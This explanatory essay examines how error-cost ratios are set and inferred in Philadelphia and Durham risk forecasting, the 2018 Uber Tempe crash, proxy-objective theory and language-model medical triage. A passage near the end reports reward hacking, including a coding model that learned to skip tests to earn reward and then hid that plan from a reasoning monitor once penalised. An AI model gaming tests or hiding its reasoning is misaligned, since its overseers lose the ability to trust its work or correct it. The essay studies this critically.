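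Durham police adopted similar categories in 2016 for people under arrest. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) used 34 predictors, including age, past offences and postcode, to advise the custody officer who decided what happened next. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that a moderate-risk forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution. High-risk suspects were not eligible, according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by the campaign group Fair Trials. A false alarm in Durham could therefore lead to a prosecution that the suspect might have avoided, whereas in Philadelphia it meant closer supervision.

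### Building the ratio into a random forest

All these models are *random forests*, collections of hundreds of decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree learns from a random sample of past cases. It splits them repeatedly, for example by age or number of past charges, and labels each final group with its most common outcome.

Majority labels work badly for rare events. Of the 30,000 cases that Berk and colleagues used to build the murder model, 322 (1.1%) led to a charge of murder or attempted murder. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted such a charge for only two people and was right about one. This is the expected result of a 0.5 threshold, which treats both errors as equally bad.

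The researchers therefore asked officials to compare the two errors. The officials thought missing a future killer would be very serious. They were not especially troubled by false positives, because the main loss would be the expense of extra services. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they agreed on a cost ratio of about 10 false positives to one missed killer.

Berk and colleagues built this into the forest by changing the mix of cases each tree learned from. The original data contained about 92 other people for every person charged. If each tree instead draws 9.2 others for every person charged, the odds of a charge are multiplied by ten. In a group whose true probability of a charge is p, the odds become 10p / (1 − p). The majority label is "high risk" when these odds exceed 1, which happens when p is above 1/11, the usual decision threshold for a cost ratio of 10.

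This is a form of class reweighting, and real forests follow the formula only roughly. The team adjusted the samples by trial and error until the forest made about ten false positives for every false negative. The team then tested the forest on 33,190 cases not used to build it.

| Forecast | Charged with murder or attempted murder | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not high risk | 198 | 30,652 |

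People in the high-risk group were about six times as likely as the average case to face such a charge, but 94% of them did not.

### Counting errors does not measure their cost

The forest made 11 false positives per false negative in the test, and 9.5 in the data used to build it. Berk and colleagues treat the second figure as confirmation that the forest had the ratio the officials wanted. But the number of errors of each kind doesn't show how bad the designers consider each kind.

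Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% risk of committing a serious crime and 9,000 others each have a 0.5% risk. A system that labels only the first group high-risk produces 800 false positives and 45 false negatives, or about 18 to one. Yet labeling only that group is the best choice whenever officials consider a missed crime between 4 and 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

If a missed killer counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the errors in the murder model's test add up to 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Labelling nobody would have missed all 345 killers, for a total of 10 × 345 = 3,450. At the officials' own ratio, the department would therefore have done better without these forecasts, or with a stricter cut-off. The labels were worthwhile only if missing one killer was worse than about 15 false alarms.

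The officials' ratio of false alarms to missed crimes is easy to accept when a false alarm leads to therapy and a less busy probation officer. They probably valued preventing a murder more highly than that ratio suggested, so anyone who wanted to debate the policy would have started from the wrong number.

Berk and colleagues also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and none changed the results enough for the officials to object. This is weak evidence that the choice was right, since the people who might be labelled did not judge it.

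### From 10 to 2.6

For the broader forecast, officials again began with a ratio of 10. The department could supervise only about 15% of its cases as high risk, and the resulting model put far more people in that category. After several attempts, the researchers produced the model that went into use in November 2011. It made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives on the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second and conclude that officials deemed a false negative about 2.6 times as costly as a false positive.

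The officials' view of serious crime may not have changed. A department that can supervise only 15% of its cases closely should choose the 15% with the highest risk, whether a missed crime is worth 5 false alarms or 50. In that case, the ratio in the table mostly reflects the staffing budget and how well the model ranks people.

The department had used three models, and Barnes and Hyatt tested all of them on 15,088 cases from 2001, none of which had gone into building the models.

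| Model | In use from | Labelled high risk | Serious offenders it labelled high risk | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2009 | 12.0% | 29.9% | 1.49 |
| B | April 2010 | 13.5% | 32.4% | 1.75 |
| C | November 2011 | 14.9% | 35.0% | 2.03 |

As managers gained experience, they allowed the high-risk group to grow. Many of the new high-risk forecasts were for people already under close supervision, and on any given day nearly half of the high-risk group was in jail.

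Compared with Model A, Model C labelled about 440 more cases high risk and identified about 70 more serious offenders. That is roughly 5.5 extra false alarms for each additional offender found, so switching to Model C made sense only at a cost ratio above 5.5. The models also used different predictors, so the cost ratio was not the only reason their results differed. Still, 5.5 describes the decision managers faced much better than the 2.03 in the last column.

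The 2001 cases also suggest that some false positives were wrong mainly about timing. Of the cases that Model C labelled high risk, 21% led to a serious charge within two years and nearly 45% within eight. These people began supervision long before the forecasts existed, so the label can't have caused the later charges. More than half, however, still had no serious charge after eight years.

### What HART missed

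Sheena Urwin, the head of criminal justice at Durham police, tested HART on 14,882 decisions about people in custody in 2013. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), she checked the forecasts HART would have made against each person's record over the next two years. The table gives shares of all cases.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence |
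|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

For Urwin, the worst error is a low-risk forecast for someone who then commits a serious offence. This happened in 108 cases, or 2.4% of the low-risk forecasts, and she concludes that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding it. But the moderate group, the one eligible for Checkpoint, included nearly seven times as many serious offenders. Altogether, HART failed to label 47% of serious offenders high risk, compared with 27% in the data used to build it.

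Urwin also describes the model as more cautious in 2013, which is true of the two most extreme errors but not of the high-risk category as a whole. For each person forecast low risk who committed a serious offence, the number forecast high risk who committed no offence rose from 2.2 to 3.1. For the high-risk category as a whole, false positives per false negative fell from 2.8 to 2.2. Three forecasts and three outcomes produce six kinds of error, so no single ratio can describe the trade-off. Nobody had adjusted the forest to be more cautious, and the 2013 figures came from applying the same forest to new people.

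HART also counted people as offenders without a conviction. Urwin examined three people who had low-risk forecasts but were counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them after the arrest, and a court found the third not guilty. Philadelphia likewise counted charges instead of convictions, partly because witnesses to murders may be too frightened to testify. That is a reasonable argument for counting murder charges, but relying on arrests and charges meant that both tools predicted what police and prosecutors would do as well as what the person would do.

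### Custody officers and the algorithm

In autumn 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own predictions for 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6% of the suspects high risk, compared with 15% for HART, and their predictions matched HART's in 56% of cases.

Different thresholds may partly explain this apparent disagreement about how dangerous the suspects were. The officers were asked to answer yes or no to whether they thought the suspect would be arrested again, and whether any new offence would be serious. Someone who says yes only when an event is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%. HART's designers deliberately made a high-risk label easier to reach. An officer and the forest could therefore give a suspect the same probability but different labels.

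Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports a later comparison of HART and the officers, based on people in custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Low-risk forecasts were right 78.8% of the time for HART and 66.5% for the officers. A random choice among three categories would be right only a third of the time, although Fair Trials calls HART's overall figure no better than flipping a coin. Calling everyone moderate risk would have been right for 48% of the 2013 cases, which is a fairer objection. Overall accuracy also counts all errors equally, whatever the cost ratio.

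### Whose costs count?

Officials have strong reasons to fear a missed crime, which can attract far more attention than two years of needless supervision. Berk and colleagues point to Willie Horton, a convicted murderer whose crimes while on temporary release from prison became an issue in the 1988 US presidential election. Judges and parole boards have been very sensitive to such cases ever since.

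The Philadelphia reports describe a false positive mainly as a waste of the department's resources. But the person wrongly labelled can also lose time, privacy and perhaps a job that doesn't fit around appointments. Closer supervision also gives that person more chances to break its rules, and Berk and colleagues note that missing an appointment can lead to prison. The ratio has no separate term for any of these harms. Patients and health professionals gave very different answers about false alarms for bowel cancer, and there is little reason to expect probationers and probation managers to agree either.

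Criminal law traditionally gives more weight to avoiding false convictions. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a cost ratio of one-tenth. Bushway (2013), in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, observes that legal research on errors mostly concerns wrongful convictions. Philadelphia's officials started from a ratio 100 times as high as Blackstone's. An unnecessary place in a support unit is far less harmful than an unjust prison sentence, which can justify much of this gap. This justification is weaker in Durham, where the label affected whether a suspect could avoid prosecution.

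Berk and colleagues reply that refusing to use a model doesn't remove the trade-off. A judge or officer who relies on intuition also makes both errors, at a ratio that nobody has stated or measured. A statistical forecast is "transparent and debatable". Their example is race, which was one of the predictors in the murder model. Removing its contribution would have raised forecasting error by 2%, and citizens could decide that a fairer process was worth the extra error.

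This is a good argument for writing the ratio down, but publication alone doesn't produce a debate. The agencies' leaders set the ratios, and Fair Trials says it is unclear whether suspects in Durham learned that an algorithm had influenced their cases. The published number can also mislead. A resident of Philadelphia who read that a missed serious crime was only 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm might reasonably be outraged, without realizing that the figure came largely from a limit on caseloads.

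Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and one of HART's designers, propose questions that a police force should answer before it uses such a tool. They ask whether the force can justify its rates of false positives and false negatives, why it prefers one error to the other, and how it will tell the people affected. The answers would probably inform the public better than a published ratio, because error rates show how many people the policy affects.

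### The same ratio can produce unequal errors

Applying one cost ratio to everyone doesn't give everyone the same chance of a false alarm. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people on probation, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Everyone's risk of a serious offence is either 40% or 5%, and the department flags anyone whose risk is above 28%, the threshold for a cost ratio of 2.6.

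| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 40% risk | 300 | 100 |
| People with a 5% risk | 700 | 900 |
| False positives | 180 | 60 |
| People who will not offend seriously | 845 | 915 |
| Their chance of a high-risk label | 21% | 7% |

Among people who will not commit a serious offence, those in A are three times as likely to receive the label as those in B. A department could make these rates equal by using different thresholds, but then it would treat two people with the same risk differently because of where they live. Expected utility theory can't settle which option to choose, because a table that scores only the forecast and the outcome doesn't include how errors are distributed across groups.

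The example also assumes that the recorded risks are accurate. Urwin accepts that people may be more likely to be arrested if police target their postcode. Those arrests can raise the area's predicted risk in the next version of a model, and the higher prediction may bring more police. In Philadelphia, Model C labelled more than a quarter of new cases from one postal district high risk, compared with about 16% overall. These figures don't show how many of the labels were wrong, or how much of the difference came from policing.

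Race was less prominent in Durham, where 97% of the people arrested were white, but postcodes can also be a proxy for poverty. Fair Trials criticized the force for buying the data company Experian's neighbourhood profiles, which had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Low Income Workers". Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reports that the force was removing some of the postcode information.

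### Why Durham stopped

Durham used HART until 2021, by which time the tool had assessed about 12,200 people, many more than once, and made 3,292 high-risk forecasts. Fair Trials reports that the force has not released figures on how many of these people it prosecuted, so the harm from its false alarms remains unknown. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and updating the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. It did not cite inaccurate forecasts or a wrong cost ratio as reasons.

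Other tools remain in use. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* describes the Active Risk Management System, which all police forces in England and Wales use. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A tool like HART, which relied heavily on criminal records and left the decision to an officer, might therefore fall outside the ban. The Act sets no cost ratio or maximum rate of false alarms for such tools, leaving that choice largely to the institutions that use them.

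## The 2018 Tempe crash: what happens when the encoded costs leave something out

Officials in Philadelphia stated how much worse a missed crime was than a false alarm. Engineers at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which developed self-driving cars, made a similar trade-off implicitly, in a rule about when a car should brake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that she was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

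The car was a Volvo to which ATG had added its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes no table of costs behind the car's behaviour. A design rule, rather than a written utility function, set the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms.

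### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
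| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system identified an emergency.

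The system then delayed its emergency response for one second, which ATG called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require deceleration greater than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, though the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently.

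After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and plan a gradual slowdown, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### What the rule left out

The second half of this rule makes sense only if a collision is equally bad at any speed, because then braking that can't prevent a crash has a downside and no benefit. A utility table with one entry for "collision" would contain the same mistake. Giving slower impacts a higher utility would have made hard braking worthwhile even when it was too late to stop.

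Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking within ATG's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to the low 30s mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. If ATG had allowed the force to build up four times as fast, as it did after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 22 or 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the limit on sudden braking mattered more than the one-second delay. That limit also reflected a preference for smooth driving over a faster response.

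The delay depended on an assumption about the operator. Let p be the probability that a detected emergency is real, and let a be the probability that the operator responds in time.

Expected cost of braking at once = (1 − p) × cost of needless braking

Expected cost of waiting = p × (1 − a) × cost of a delayed response

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of detected emergencies are real and that a delayed response to a real one is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking. Braking at once has an expected cost of 0.95. If the operator responds 99% of the time, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 and is the better choice. If she responds less than about 98% of the time, braking at once is better.

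The NTSB found that the operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. If she missed every emergency while looking down, the cost of waiting would be 17 in this example. The cost ratio is the same in both cases, so the error is in the assumption about how people behave.

### Other causes of the crash

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. The NTSB also blamed ATG's weak safety culture, because people are known to be bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails. ATG had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

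ATG had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking for unrelated reasons. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as ATG's, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB listed two further contributing factors: Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had supervised the testing of automated cars too loosely.

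ATG later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and made the system keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. ATG reported no increase in needless hard braking, which suggests that the old rule had given up safety for little benefit. But by then ATG was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

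### When cars brake for nothing

ATG's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States over their automatic emergency braking, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The front camera software could make them brake too early and unexpectedly. Consumer Reports (2026) counted 376 reports to the company, including four crashes in which another vehicle ran into the back of a Hyundai, and four injuries. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* quotes the company's description of the camera software as "conservatively tuned", which here meant that caution about missing a hazard led to more braking for hazards that weren't there.

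A larger number of false alarms can do less harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, into reports of cars slowing for no apparent reason while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, but identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

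A single cost for "needless braking" would treat these two problems alike. The harm depends on how hard the car brakes and how close the next vehicle is, so a designer who cares about both errors needs to include both factors in the cost. Neither set of reports shows how many collisions the same systems prevented, so we can't use them to determine the right cost ratio.

### Optimizing an incomplete objective

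In Tempe, the omissions were part of a fixed rule, and the car did not search for ways to exploit them. A system that keeps changing the world to improve its score can make the loss from an omission much larger. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must happen.

They describe the world by a number of attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, an objective that mentions only some of them. The model has four main assumptions:

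- More of any attribute is better, if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot keeps improving it towards the highest achievable value.

If the robot settled in a final state where an attribute that the proxy doesn't include was still above its minimum, it could reduce that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does include. This would raise the proxy, so the state can't have been final. Every omitted attribute must therefore end at its minimum. The robot reduces these attributes only to free resources that raise the proxy elsewhere.

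Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designer's utility is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and the robot raises revenue and engagement equally.

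| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, utility rises from 16 to 20 as the proxy score improves. After that, the robot's actions lower utility while its proxy score keeps rising. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy and lowers utility by 1.86. A designer who tested the system only up to the third row would have no reason to suspect a problem.

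The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem concerns losses of any size. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The proof starts from the lowest level of utility the person would accept, whatever that is. Among the feasible states at or above this level, one has the highest proxy value. From there, the robot can lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes. This gives a higher proxy value than any acceptable state has, so a robot that pursues the maximum proxy value must end up in an unacceptable state. The same argument works for any lower level of utility, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

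For a case with no such floor, take two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed zero. Utility is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), so each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and each further loss subtracts more. Both attributes start at zero, and the proxy includes only x. When the robot has raised x to 1 and lowered y to −1, utility is −1.1. At 3 and −3 it is −18.1, and it continues to fall without limit.

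These results hold whatever method the robot uses, but they depend on strong assumptions. Real systems often stop long before they reach the maximum, and their owners change the objective when they notice harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such changes can help. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough, the person can guarantee an improvement by naming the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the website example, these are revenue and engagement until the third row, where all four attributes are equal and the person should stop the robot. People revised the ACAS X costs repeatedly in a similar way, examining the results before each change.

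The other remedy, keeping the omitted attributes constant, works in the model, but a designer who forgot an attribute can't easily tell the robot to protect it.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should not take its objective literally. They assumed that designers choose a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, because it works well in the situations the designers have in mind. The reward function is therefore evidence of what the designers want in those situations, but little evidence of what they want in others.

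Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it where there is no lava and doesn't mention lava in the reward. A literal robot that later encounters lava will drive straight across if that is the shortest route. *Inverse reward design* instead uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards could explain the stated one:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

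The middle term is higher when the stated reward leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under the true reward. It is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If the designer had secretly liked grass, a reward that penalizes grass would have led to bad results in training, so the robot can largely rule this out. But a designer who hates lava and one who loves it could both have written the same reward, because there was no lava in training. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward.

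Suppose an agent can take a four-step path across one square of lava or an eight-step path around it. Each step has a value of −1, and the true value of the lava square is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20.

| Value of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward would still cross the lava, because the uncertainty cancels out in the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. This departs from expected utility theory, and its drawback is that the robot would also have avoided the strange square if it had contained gold.

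"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the given reward literally, even when they had no sensor that identified lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robots, and its labels made it harder for the others to judge how uncertain to be. The method also requires a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the test considered only rewards that were weighted sums of measured features.

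Herzberg's crossing in ATG's test is only partly comparable to the lava. A system that became more cautious when its classifications kept changing might have slowed down in time. But pedestrians crossing mid-block were not unforeseen. ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training covered them. ATG needed to use what it already knew about these pedestrians. A car that always planned for the worst case would also brake for many harmless objects, the problem that ATG wanted to avoid and that led to Hyundai's recall.

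### From alarms to systems that act

A predictor that only compares a probability with a threshold can also have an incomplete utility function, but the damage is limited. Suppose a hospital uses a cost ratio of 9, but including the harm of alarm fatigue would make it 4. The alarm should sound at a 20% risk but sounds at 10%. The mistake affects only patients with risks between these values, and it is worst at 10%, where the expected cost is 0.9 for an alarm and 0.4 for silence. The predictor can't find new patients for whom the mistake is larger, or take resources from one part of the hospital to improve its score in another.

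Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a fixed threshold, because it requires a system that can keep moving resources between things people value. Their advice to review the objective regularly still applies, and so does the main idea of inverse reward design, which implies that a cost ratio is evidence about what the people who chose it wanted in the setting they had in mind. Philadelphia's officials chose 10 to 1 when a high-risk label meant extra support, so their choice is weak evidence about the right ratio when a label can lead to prosecution.

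The boundary is less clear when designers train a predictor on an incomplete score. The finished model may only raise alarms, but training searches a huge number of possible models for one that scores well, and that search can find a weakness in the score even if the model never plans anything. The sepsis system whose first alarms typically came 27 hours before onset may be an example.

Acting over time can also magnify a very small error in the objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system whose reward function gives a little credit for an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points but is followed by 99 time steps with no reward, and the designer mistakenly awards 5 points for every time step spent at the intermediate stage. This mistake would do no harm in a single choice between 100 points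 and 5. Over many time steps, however, the system can earn an average of 5 points per step by staying at the intermediate stage and only 1 by pursuing the goal repeatedly, so it will stay there forever and its true reward will be zero.

Learned systems find such weaknesses in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at OpenAI, where a language model was trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run and to make the testing software skip tests, so it earned the reward without solving the task.

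The model often wrote down its plan to do this while reasoning about the task, so a second model could detect many cases by reading that reasoning. The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning that revealed such a plan. A moderate amount of training with the penalty helped. With more training, the model kept cheating on the tests but stopped writing down its plan. The penalty made the objective more complete, but a model could still satisfy it by hiding the plan, and the tests still rewarded programs that didn't work.

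## Emergency triage by language models: recovering the costs a model was never told

Uber's engineers wrote their trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms into a braking rule. Language models usually give medical advice without such a rule. A model that advises people whether to go to hospital can miss an emergency or send patients to an emergency department needlessly, and usually nobody has specified how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Researchers have therefore tried to infer this cost ratio from the model's answers.

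### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give people health guidance, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. The company said the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people with urgent symptoms were likely to ask it anyway. Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it performed triage, the sorting of patients by urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

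Clinicians wrote 60 short descriptions of patients, called *vignettes*. Each had 16 versions, which differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles such as lack of insurance, and in whether the patient quoted someone else's opinion of the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

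In 64 of these cases, the physicians who set the correct answers accepted only the emergency department. ChatGPT Health recommended it in 31 of them (48%) and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in the other 33. A later reanalysis found that it also recommended the emergency department for about 10% of patients without an emergency.

The 64 emergencies were versions of just four vignettes, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes.

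| Condition | Missed, with test results | Missed, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check on textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 attempts.

The system's explanations for the asthma cases point to two possible faults. It may have given these patients too low a probability of an emergency, or required too high a probability before acting. In one answer it noted a rise in carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Requiring proof suggests a high decision threshold. It also noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", which is a reason to think an emergency less likely. The two faults can't be distinguished from the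 error rates alone.

### Separating the probability from the decision

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate the two faults by giving language models the same vignettes with two different prompts, in separate conversations. The first prompt asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs or a decision. The second asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately, yes or no.

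If a model followed a fixed cost ratio exactly, it would refer every patient whose stated probability was above the decision threshold and nobody below it. Real models are less consistent, so the researchers fitted a *logistic choice model*, which assumes that referral becomes steadily more likely as its advantage grows. The choice model sets the log odds of referral equal to the expected cost of not referring minus that of referring, with p for the stated probability:

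log odds of referral = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = −c_FP + (c_FN + c_FP) × p

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of patients referred to patients not referred. The right-hand side is a straight line in p, whose intercept gives the cost of a false positive and whose slope gives the sum of the two costs.

Suppose a model gives these answers for 500 invented patients:

| Stated probability | Patients | Referred | Log odds |
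|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | −2.9 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 12 | −2.0 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 88 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 98 | 3.9 |

The log odds of referral lie close to the line −4 + 20p, where p is the stated probability. This implies a cost of 4 for a false positive and 20 − 4 = 16 for a false negative, a ratio of 4. The model refers half of the patients at a stated probability of 0.20, which is the decision threshold for that ratio.

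Only the ratio of the costs is meaningful here, because their size depends on how consistent the model is. A model whose answers followed −1 + 5p would also have a ratio of 4, but it would refer 32% of patients at a stated probability of 0.05 and only 73% at 0.40. Yamin and colleagues therefore also checked what share of decisions agreed with the threshold implied by the fitted ratio, and found it was generally between 80% and 100%.

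The method compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so it can be used without knowing the correct answers. But if those probabilities are inaccurate, a model can have a reassuring implied ratio and still make unsafe decisions. Suppose half of the patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.20 really have an emergency. Its implied ratio is still 4, but it refers patients only when their true risk reaches 50%, as if both errors were equally bad.

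### What the reanalysis found

The study tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Each ran at three levels of reasoning, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it answers, which gave 18 configurations. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini.

The main analysis left out 384 cases for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. A larger analysis counted these as emergencies and added 288 textbook cases.

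| | Main analysis | Larger analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 576 | 1,248 |
| Emergencies | 64 | 640 |
| Other cases | 512 | 608 |
| AUROC with high reasoning | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88–0.94 |

The models thus ranked patients well by urgency. In the main analysis, the GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek models caught 94–100% of emergencies without being told the error costs, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. A model with the worst of both figures, 94% and 28%, would still catch 29 more of the 64 emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, with about 92 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a missed emergency costs more than 3.2 times as much as a false alarm.

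The comparison is not quite fair because ChatGPT Health chose from four levels, while the other models could answer only yes or no. A model that would have advised seeing a doctor the next day could not give that advice, and may have given yes as the safer answer.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against needless referrals explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure, and more of it than poor diagnosis does. Their best evidence is that GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals, when the prompt stated a cost ratio of 5 or 10. Lowering the referral threshold alone would normally add false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from more consistent decisions.

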